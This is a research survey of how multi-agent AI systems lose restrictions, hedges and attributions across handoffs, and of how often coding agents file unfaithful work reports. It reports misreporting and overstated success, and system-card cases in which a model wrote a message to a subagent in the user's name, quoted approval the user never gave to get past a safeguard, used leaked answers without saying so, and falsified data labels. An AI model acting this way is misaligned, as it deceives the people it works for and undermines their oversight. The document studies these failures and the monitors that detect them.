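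The researchers had written the scenarios themselves, so they repeated the measurement on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, an existing dataset about privacy and agents. Qualifications scored 0.47 in open summaries and 0.28 in shorter ones, while facts stayed between 0.94 and 0.99. Each PrivacyLens case lists a rule about who may receive the private information, and the researchers counted that rule as the qualification. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how clearly the agent's log expressed the rule.

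### When a lost restriction becomes a leak

A missing restriction does harm only if the receiver then reveals the private detail. Wang and colleagues tested whether receivers do so by writing the handoff messages themselves and varying only the restriction. They combined 12 scenarios with four kinds of request, such as one for an audit trail, which gave 48 outputs per model with the restriction and 48 without it. When the message contained the private detail and an explicit restriction, GPT-5 mini revealed the detail twice and DeepSeek once. Without the restriction, GPT-5 mini revealed it all 48 times and DeepSeek 37 times.

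They then tried five levels of wording. In the next table, the first number in each cell is how many outputs contained the private detail or a listed equivalent. The number in brackets comes from a judge model that also checked for paraphrases and broader hints.

| Restriction in the message | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 (48) | 38 (47) | 35 (48) |
| "Use discretion" | 35 (44) | 24 (36) | 18 (31) |
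| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 (10) | 5 (6) | 2 (1) |
| "X is confidential" | 2 (8) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 (2) | 2 (1) | 1 (2) |

With "use discretion", the three models leaked in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases. With any of the clearer wordings, they leaked in less than 15%, although by the judge's count GPT-5 mini leaked in 21% with the polite request and 17% with "confidential". Replacing "use discretion" with a polite request brought the largest improvement. Both wordings are mild, but the polite request specifies the action to avoid, while a receiver told to "use discretion" has to work out what to protect and from whom.

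Receivers can't be relied on to add a restriction that the sender left out. The researchers read 40 handoff messages written from material that didn't mention privacy. Nearly all of them passed on the sensitive fact, but only three included any limit on its use.

Agents also leak without any handoff. In a control test, a single agent read the whole transcript, including the original restrictions, and answered the request directly. GPT-5 mini leaked in 20 of 48 cases, DeepSeek in 11, and the flagship model in only one. When GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek instead received a handoff message with an explicit restriction, they leaked in two cases and one case, respectively. Access to the full record is therefore not enough if the agent fails to apply what it reads. The comparison doesn't show that handoffs protect privacy, because the researchers had worded the restrictions in those messages as clear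 instructions.

When each agent could recall only part of the previous message, the survival score for qualifications fell between the first and third hops, by 0.38 with GPT-5 mini and by 0.28 with DeepSeek. But leaks did not rise steadily over the three hops, because later agents sometimes dropped the private fact along with its restriction. A developer who counted only leaks might conclude that the restriction was surviving. When agents could replay the full message, any loss after the first hop was too small to distinguish from zero.

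### Instructions, redaction and audience lists

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to prevent leaks. With prompts and message formats meant to protect private information, GPT-5 mini still leaked in 58 of 288 cases and DeepSeek in 42. An instruction to pass on as little as possible stopped every leak with DeepSeek, but GPT-5 mini still leaked in 8 of 48 cases.

Software that deleted known private phrases from the messages reduced exact matches to zero for both models, but the outputs could still reveal the information. In one case, the software removed "lost their job", but the receiver wrote that nobody should share the person's "employment status". Two outside reviewers checked 130 outputs and agreed that 10 still revealed something private. They disagreed about another 27, so 10 is a conservative count.

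The third method attached a list of permitted audiences to every fact. The receiver could mention a fact only if the current audience was on the fact's list, and private details had an empty list. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek leaked in none of 48 cases and completed all the tasks. The researchers then damaged the lists to find out whether the benefit came from their structure or their content. The table shows the leaks out of 48 in that test, including a new run with the correct lists.

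| What the receiver got | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct audience list | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Explicit restriction in ordinary words | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| List with a broadened or weakened audience | 10 | 4 | 15 |
| Misspelled or obscured field name | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| Inconsistent format | 40 | 22 | 33 |
| Reversed or contradictory permissions | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| No restriction | 43 | 39 | 36 |

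Reversing the permissions was about as harmful as removing them. A list with reversed permissions can still have the right fields and types, so it could pass a format check. Smaller errors did less damage. When 5% of the audience labels were wrong, the models leaked in two or three cases out of 48, and when 30% were wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15. Task success fell too, to about 91% and 87%, because some errors hid facts the receiver needed.

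The explicit restriction in ordinary words prevented leaks about as well as the correct list. The list's advantage is that software can read and check it. The researchers took the correct lists from their own annotations, but in a working system, an agent would have to build them from conversations and could make the same omissions as when it writes a summary.

### What happens to certainty and attribution over a chain

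In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) followed hedges, quotations and attributed opinions through chains of 100 agents running Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 chains for each text. The agents were told to share "the important parts" of what they received, so they condensed the text and chose what to keep. The relay agents in the study of twelve known facts, by contrast, had to reissue a complete brief.

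One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. It contained 26 items that the researchers tracked, including names, dates, percentages, two quotations and two hedges. By the end of a chain, the text was about 50 words long and kept 8.8 of the items on average. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 hops. The city's name survived in every chain, but hedges, quotations, percentages and people's claims had half-lives of one to three hops. A final agent told to rewrite the message for a human reader restored almost nothing.

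Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the loss of hedges as "certainty inflation", in which a tentative claim arrives as a firm one. The counts do not establish this, because the agents may have dropped the claims altogether. One of the two hedges was a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", and the researchers did not track whether later messages said that it would increase. Losing the hedge would mislead a receiver about the claim's certainty only if the claim itself still arrived.

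Their second experiment measured certainty directly. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hesitant to extremely assertive. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the original texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops, all ten texts averaged about 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The hesitant texts gained up to 1.78 points, and the assertive ones lost up to 2.60.

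Agents therefore do not always make claims sound more certain, and in this experiment they also toned down exaggeration. But a receiver at the end of the chain could hardly tell a text that began as speculation from one that began as a firm assertion, so the wording no longer showed how much to trust the claim. The starting texts also differed in more than tone, although the researchers describe their factual content as identical. The moderate texts say that sweeteners can help reduce calories, while the most extreme one says that they "have eliminated the need for sugar entirely". Some of the movement towards the middle may come from agents dropping claims like that one.

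The agents also removed the attribution of opinions from another text, which set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, using phrases such as "one perspective" and "some observers suggest". After 100 hops, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the messages still mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. The messages increasingly presented the subject as a framework or a list of principles instead of a disagreement between people. An agent that received such a list could not tell that it contained contested opinions.

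### How human readers judged the results

Ghafouri and Ferrara also had about 200 people for each kind of text read either the original or a version that had been through the chain and the final rewrite. On four factual questions about the library article, readers of the original averaged 81% correct and readers of the later version averaged 42%. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who opposed the plan. The second group also rated the text as less informative, so they noticed that something was missing but could not know what.

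With the sweetener texts, however, readers found the versions from the end of the chain more credible than the originals, whether the original was hesitant (4.42 against 3.78 on a seven-point scale) or assertive (4.31 against 3.42). They also thought the later versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. But the originals were written to sound unusually timid or overconfident, so readers may simply have preferred more natural prose. Greater credibility did not make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

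The researchers conclude that relayed text seems more authoritative while containing less information, but they tested the two parts of this conclusion on different texts. They measured factual recall for the library article and credibility for the sweetener texts. Readers of the text about personal data noticed the loss of balance, and their rating of how fairly it presented several perspectives fell from 5.90 to 4.85.

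### Why a hedge is easy to drop

A sentence usually still makes sense without its hedge. If an agent deletes "probably" from "the fault is probably in the home network", the next agent still gets a complete and useful statement, whereas it could not act if "home network" were missing. Removing a hedge therefore rarely causes a visible failure that would prompt someone to look for it. An agent asked to pass on only the important parts may also judge the hedge unimportant, because the next step often needs only the answer.

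A message's format can also remove doubt. A search tool takes one query and a price field takes one number, even if the sender was undecided between two. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a many-to-one mapping: senders with very different levels of doubt produce the same output. A receiver can then trust an uncertain decision because it arrives as a tidy record or a valid tool call, which the paper calls "confidence laundering".

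The label on the qualifications does not explain their loss. Wang and colleagues changed it from "context" to "instructions" without changing the content, to test a version of the idea that models treat hedges and restrictions as background and facts as substance. Survival scores moved by no more than about 0.07 in either direction. A stronger instruction about what to keep raised Qwen3-32B's score by about 0.13 but did not reliably help DeepSeek.

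### Why the receiver's confidence does not reveal earlier doubt

Suppose one researcher agent works out the installed price of a freezer ten times and gets $40,000 six times and $46,000 four times. A second agent gets $40,000 all ten times. Both send the message "Installed price: $40,000". A developer might hope to detect the difference by measuring how confident the agent that receives the message is in its own answer.

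A common measure uses the probability that the model assigns to the words it writes. As *UMAS* (2026) sets it out, the score for an answer y with T tokens, given an input x, is:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), summed over t = 1 to T

The input x is everything the receiver can see. The researcher's ten attempts are not part of it, so the score is the same whichever researcher sent the message. If the receiver repeats the price with a probability of 0.98, its confidence is 0.98 in both cases. But if the uncertain researcher is right 60% of the time, the receiver's answer is right only about 59% of the time (0.98 × 0.60). Asking the receiver again would not help, because it would still be reading the price from the same message.

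*Lost in Communication* tests this in a two-agent handoff, where a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator relays the reply. It applies four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models. The tasks involve recalling knowledge learned in training, estimating magnitudes, and using tools. The paper introduces the term "vanishing uncertainty" for a signal of doubt that fades between the agent that produces it and the agent that relies on it.

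The subagent's and orchestrator's uncertainty scores were only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was fixed. Because the orchestrator was relaying an answer, a bad summary cannot explain the whole difference between the scores. An agent can be sure that it is repeating a statement correctly without any information about whether the statement is true.

A receiver can sometimes find its own reasons to doubt a claim. It may know that $40,000 is implausibly low, or open the price list and find that installation costs extra. Shi and colleagues accept that such checks are useful and often necessary, but each check produces a new estimate from new information. It does not recover the sender's reasons for hesitating, so the receiver may doubt the wrong thing or miss the problem.

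### Sending the doubt with the answer

The sender can instead attach its uncertainty to the message. In a comparison by Shi and colleagues, this made receivers less overconfident with every model tested. But the purchasing agent cannot tell from a single score, such as "60% confident", whether to call the supplier, reread the price list or ask what the company meant by "installed". The honest reports of 50% in the cable-connector example had the same weakness.

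An uncertainty score can also lose its link to the claim it qualifies when the format changes, as *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns. Suppose the researcher is 60% sure that the price includes installation. If the planner puts "confidence: 0.6" at the top of the whole record, it changes what the number means, and the purchasing agent may start to doubt the supplier's name.

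Shi and colleagues propose sending information taken from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They had a small Qwen model answer each of a set of questions several times and treated disagreement between its answers as a sign of doubt. The signal from the activations revealed this doubt better than the answer alone, a numerical score or a written statement of uncertainty. The test used only one model and one set of questions, and it did not measure whether a team of agents solved more tasks. Developers also need access to the model's internals, which many commercial services do not provide, and people cannot read the signal directly.

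Other designs estimate uncertainty separately from the message. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) maps which outputs each agent relied on and uses the map to estimate the chance that a new output is wrong, including the risk from errors in earlier outputs. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) samples several answers from a worker agent, and the orchestrator uses the disagreement between them to decide what to do next. This method misses mistakes that the worker repeats in every sample, because the answers then agree.

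Evidence may be more useful to a receiving agent than a statement of doubt. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents sent an orchestrator a report on their progress, uncertainty and obstacles; a request for a change of plan; and the tool results that supported it. Removing any of these lowered the success rate, and removing the tool results lowered it most. With the tool results, the orchestrator could judge for itself how far to trust the report. The test does not isolate the value of expressing doubt, because the progress report covered more than uncertainty. Each result also averages only two runs.

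## Well-formed reports that misstate what was done

When an agent finishes its part of a task, it reports what it did, and the recipient uses the report to decide what to do next. In the freezer example, the planner's entry "confirmed_with_supplier" was a misreport because nobody had contacted the supplier. Coding agents rarely seem to invent a whole action like this. More often, they do some of the work and then overstate the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports.

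### Checking reports against the record of the work

The reports come from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who agreed to share their logs. The agents had to summarize long sessions in their own words, so the study concerns condensed and interpreted accounts.

Yang and colleagues found problem cases using labels from an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a language model searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something an agent had done, and 16,118 episodes remained after a second check. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a failed upload had succeeded.

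Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these labels and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake, which left 395 claims. They compared each claim with the original request, the agent's tool calls and the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support, so an unfaithful claim may still be true. They counted later test results only if these were for the same version of the software under the same conditions.

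The records were not enough to settle 56 of the claims. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339 into types, with an average kappa of 0.76.

### The wrong branch and the wrong version

In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project) that was based on a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project, so the pull request did not change. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried another branch name, which also had no effect, before it found that it had been pushing to the wrong copy.

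In another case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result listed an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

The last row of this table shows invented status records that the two agents could have sent.

| | Pull request | Live service |
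|---|---|---|
| What was true | The merge existed, the tests passed and a push succeeded | The agent had pushed the fix, and the running service was healthy |
| What the agent wrongly inferred | The pull request now contained the merge | The running service now contained the fix |
| Possible status record | `status: done; tests_passed: 225; push: succeeded` | `status: deployed; fix_pushed: true; health_check: passed` |

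In both records, only the status is false, and it holds a permitted value, so a schema would accept it. Extra fields might not reveal the error. If the schema required a branch name, the first agent could truthfully give the branch it had pushed to, and the receiver would need to know that the pull request used a different one. If the schema required a version, the second agent could enter the version it had just pushed.

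### The types of unfaithful claim

The table shows how Yang and colleagues classified the 339 claims. Some claims belong to more than one type.

| Category | Type | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success (69.3%) | Work called complete when a required part is missing | 110 |
| | Promised behaviour that fails under a condition the claim covers | 71 |
| | An intermediate step or check treated as proof that something works | 56 |
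| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong result of a check | 21 |
| | Wrong account of what the agent did | 13 |
| | Wrong number | 11 |
| Faulty technical explanations (12.4%) | Unproven cause stated as fact | 25 |
| | Incorrect rule about how software behaves | 17 |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Work or results credited to the wrong object | 13 |
| | Work or results credited to the wrong version | 12 |
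| | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 |

Claims with no supporting action fall mainly under wrong accounts of what the agent did, a category with only 13 examples. Even in these cases, the agent may have done some of the work. One agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, including a chart button, but for the button it had imported the necessary code and never used it.

Reports that claim more than the agent checked are much more common. One agent tested whether a rebuilt plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program that normally runs it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung when the user tried it. Another agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page set its own limit of 100,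 so the new default had no effect.

The health check on the old service is an example of a result attached to the wrong version. In a similar case, an agent said its fix was "already on that PR", although the project had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed. The "Done" report belongs under missing work, because the agent had made the right changes but not delivered them.

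The classification has no separate type for failures that an agent omits from its report. In the closest example, an agent filtered a code checker's output to lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." The same line can appear when the tool has found errors, and a later check did find one. Because the study began with claims that users had disputed, it could easily miss a report that never mentioned a failed test.

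In one case, an agent investigating a silent audio player delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The agent dropped the hedge in its final report and stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated that component as the cause. Presenting a possible explanation as a diagnosis could misdirect later repairs.

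### What happened when users objected

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases until the agent or user stopped working on the problem. On average, each took 4.3 more user turns, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The median time was 5.6 minutes. These times exclude the user's time between messages.

Users often supplied the evidence themselves. One rebuilt the software and tried it again, and another reported that an automated build was still failing and offered the agent access to a Windows machine. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of messages about these problems, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that first challenged a claim, the figure was still 30.7%. Some of this dissatisfaction may come from the broken software rather than the false report.

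### How common misreports are

Cases that users noticed cannot show how often reports are wrong, so Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random. They took at most one report from each, which gave them 435 usable work reports. One researcher checked the claims against the records, and another verified the results. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test.

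Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers could not resolve every claim, so they may have missed some unfaithful ones. The sample consists of public projects whose developers volunteered their logs, so companies' private projects may differ.

Other studies give very different rates, partly because they count different things.

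| Reports examined | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding reports from SWE-chat | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% of 435 |
| Customer-service benchmark | Failed runs that ended with a false claim of success | 35.6% of 1,730 |
| Personal-app benchmark | Failed runs with a stated outcome in which the agent recorded success | 75.8% of 1,879 |
| Training runs of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Runs in which the final report clearly contradicted what the model did | 0.18% |

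*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports both benchmark rates. In the personal-app tasks, agents using older models such as GPT-4o wrote either "success" or "fail" in a status field, and software separately checked whether they had completed the task. Advani excluded agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, because their status field carried no information. The customer-service agents used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They made false claims in about a third of failed runs but only 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded.

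The 0.18% comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Anthropic used an automated classifier designed to flag only clear contradictions, so it probably misses many of the overstatements that make up most of the developer cases. A difference between companies is unlikely to explain the gap, because Claude models also wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues could use. But the two datasets cover different model versions, and training tasks differ from developers' requests.

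On a shared set of training tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.16% to 0.30% for newer models, including Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found fewer false claims of completion in simulated conversations with Mythos 5.1 than with earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions it uses to discourage such behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor gave low-severity flags to 13.6% of Astra's responses and 19.5% of Sol's. These flags cover other behaviour as well as overstated success, so the percentages are not rates of false reports.

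Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of developers' objections, even as objections became less frequent overall. The rise was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools when each was considered separately. Some of the increase may be due to growth in the number of command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common.

None of these rates is specific to reports that subagents send to orchestrators. Anthropic says its audit covers multi-agent situations relatively thinly. In those tests, one investigating model plays the other agents, so the tests may not reproduce how real teams of agents behave.

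### Honest error and deliberate deception

A claim that doesn't match the records is unfaithful even if the agent had no indication that it was false. It is deceptive only if the agent recognised that it was untrue and made it anyway. In the live-service case, the health result showed the old version, so the evidence was available to the agent. But the agent may not have connected that version with the missing fix, and its actions would look the same whether or not it had.

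A later admission does not show whether the agent had detected the mistake when it reported, since it may have found the mistake only when a user's challenge prompted it to check. Tang and colleagues could not tell from the conversations what caused 48% of the misreports. They suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion more than accurate reporting, but they did not test this.

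A model's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence that a misstatement was deliberate. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a subagent refused to post a code review without direct instructions from the user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that a new subagent might treat its opening prompt as the user's instruction. It then started one with a message in the user's name, which said "I wrote the body and the six inline comments myself". The user had written only "post". A safeguard blocked the command. The false message was unlikely to be an honest mistake, because the model had stated what it was meant to achieve.

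In another case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion that would free computing power for an experiment. It passed the check by quoting words the user had never written. Anthropic found that the model worked around safeguards, as it did here, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

Anthropic also looked for evidence inside a model, using a tool that translates internal activations into words. In some cases, an early version of Mythos 5.1 appeared to treat a caveat as important but left it out of the response. Most of the transcripts came from that early version, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so the cases do not show how often this happens. The tool's descriptions are also model-generated and could be wrong.

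A model that misreports its work less often can still be less honest in other ways. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models, but it was more likely than recent Claude models to assert falsehoods when instructed to.

The prompt can also affect whether a model falsifies data. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested models for OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo warns that Astra's low rate is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, because it often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

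### A successful task can have a false report

In one of the SWE-chat cases, an agent created and saved four to-do files but reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14 instead of 10. In the customer-service benchmark, by contrast, agents in 753 of the 1,730 failed runs acknowledged that they could not complete the task. Measuring only task success would give them no credit for these honest reports.

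A report can also leave out how the agent succeeded. Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the answer was already in the files, such as in an earlier version of the code. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time, although the sample was small. Tests of the finished code would not reveal the omission.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring the work and the report separately. An evaluator would compare three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one with too many hedges. All three would receive the same task score but different report scores. Including the hedged report matters because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by saying very little about what it had achieved. The researchers have not yet tested whether training on these scores improves reporting.

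### Why receivers rarely notice

The developers who caught these misreports could check the work itself by opening the pull request, restarting the plugin or rebuilding the software. An orchestrator often receives only the subagent's final message. That message may describe real edits and passing tests, so the orchestrator has little reason to check further unless it knows which required result is missing.

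Advani's customer-service results suggest that agents are less likely to falsely claim success when the user can also check the system. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the system, 45% and 47% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. In telecom tasks, where a simulated user could also check the system, 3% did. The tasks differed in other ways, and only telecom gave the user access, so the comparison does not prove that access caused the difference.

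Agents also rarely correct themselves unless challenged. Among the problems of all types that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, agents fixed 3% unprompted and 91% after the developer objected. Most conversations did not show whether anyone fixed the problem. If nobody objects, a false claim can enter a lasting record, as happened when the agent wrote the wrong to-do count into a project file. Later agents may then repeat the claim, as the relay agents did with a planted name.

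A reviewer can miss an error even when it has the full trace. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The judges read the conversation and tool results, and in one version also saw the exact requirements. Their best AUROC was 0.65, which means the judge had a 65% chance of rating a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to believe that the agent had finished, whether or not it had.

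Yang and colleagues had better results with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the preceding work. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports and compared it with a baseline that used the same model and records but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The published rates imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful.

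| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Average F1 for faithful and unfaithful claims | 93.1% | 80.4% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have added infinite scrolling, but users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy, which the baseline missed. In another, FaithDetector flagged a claim that installing software had created a certain file, because the agent had not confirmed afterwards that the file existed. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

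FaithDetector may have done better than Advani's judges because it used a newer model or because it checked individual claims instead of the whole task. The two tests also used different data, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, in which case its real accuracy would be lower.

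## Ways to prevent, detect and repair the loss

FaithDetector finds false claims after an agent has written its report. Builders can also act earlier, by keeping the work in one agent, changing what agents pass on, or giving the receiving agent access to the original evidence.

### Avoiding the handoff

Giving the whole task to one agent removes the handoffs at which information can be lost or distorted. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for this approach in 2025. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a coding task among agents to a game of telephone. In the example of a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one agent might draw the scenery and another the bird. Their styles may clash even if neither agent leaves a fact out of its report, because agents make many small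 choices without mentioning them.

Anthropic, by contrast, built a research system made up of several agents. Its 2025 account of the system acknowledged the heavy token use, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's figure of 15 times as many tokens. Tran and Kiela cite the account for the claim that much of the advantage comes from extra computation. The two companies were largely describing different work. Several agents can search for separate pieces of information at once, but the code they write has to fit together.

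Anthropic's later advice moved closer to Yan's. In April 2026, Anthropic told teams that had already chosen a multi-agent design to start with an orchestrator and subagents, and to divide the work by the context each agent needs rather than by type of task. By October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explained when to merge subagents back into the main agent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, describes the systems this advice was meant for as resembling a company's organisation chart, with different teams building separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns.

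The suggested replacement is a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. According to Cornelißen, this often worked better in Anthropic's customer projects than a team of subagents or one very long prompt, and one customer measured about twice the speed. Anthropic did not name the customers, and a handful of projects is too few to estimate how often the change would help.

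Anthropic's *Articles* describes a November 2026 project in which 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. Software can check each step of a formal proof, so an agent does not have to rely on another agent's claim that a step is correct.

A single agent gives up the benefits of splitting the work, such as speed, separate permissions and review with a fresh context. It can still lose information through compaction, as the agent that deleted emails did.

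### When splitting the work pays

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same tools and matched total computation at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and software joined their answers. The other three kinds had an orchestrator, discussion between equals, or both.

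| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (equals) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (equals) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
| Software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% (both) | 44.4% (independent) |
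| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (both) | 17.0% (independent) |

The table somewhat overstates the teams' performance because it shows only the best of four designs for each benchmark. The command-line and software results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences in them could be due to chance.

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study company filings, regulatory news and business operations separately before an orchestrator combines the findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages about these unnecessary jobs used tokens the agents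 needed for the task.

The study also found that agents can overlook information even without a handoff. Single agents failed to use something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. This measure covers reasoning in general, so it does not show how much information the teams' handoff messages preserved.

The study also reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

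Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. But it depends on a statistical interaction between single-agent success and team size, which was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. The office tasks are an exception, because a single agent solved 62.9% of them and teams of equals still did slightly better.

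Tran and Kiela tested agent designs without tools on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave every design the same limit on reasoning tokens and divided it among the agents in each team. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
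| Pipeline of steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles, same question | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Several answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The researchers discount the results at 100 tokens because that limit left too little room for useful reasoning in any design. With 10,000 tokens, the three designs in which agents worked on the whole question scored within a point of the single agent. The two that split the question into parts were still 2.7 and 3.9 points behind with the same limit.

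Sometimes the correct answer appeared in a system's reasoning but not in its final answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token limit, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the pipeline got right. The pipeline lost the correct answer this way in 23 of the 124, and the single agent did so in 9 of the 72.

Builders often split work to keep irrelevant material out of an agent's context. When Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences, the single agent's lead over the pipeline shrank but did not disappear. The pipeline did clearly better only after more severe damage, such as replacing 70% of the text with random tokens. They ran these tests with only one model.

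The studies disagree on whether teams can outperform single agents at equal cost, but they also tested different tasks. Agents can research parts of a financial analysis separately, whereas each step of a multi-step question depends on the previous answer. Cost also depends on team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent to build applications, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

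### Passing the full history

If a builder does split the work, the sender does not have to choose what to include if the whole conversation is passed on. Frameworks differ in whether they do this by default. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the new agent takes over and sees everything said so far, according to the SDK's *Handoffs* documentation. In Anthropic's Claude Code, subagents work in their own context and return only their results.

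| System | What the receiver sees by default | What returns to the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | The whole conversation | Nothing; the new agent takes over |
| UK AISI framework, handoff | The conversation without system messages | The receiver's messages join the conversation |
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | A delegation message | The final result |
| Claude Code, fork | The parent's whole conversation | The final result |

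According to the release notes *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, OpenAI switched on a different treatment of the history, called nested handoffs, by default in version 0.6.0 and made it optional again in 0.7.0, so developers who relied on the defaults would have seen different behaviour in the two versions. Developers can also add filters, and OpenAI supplies one that removes all tool calls.

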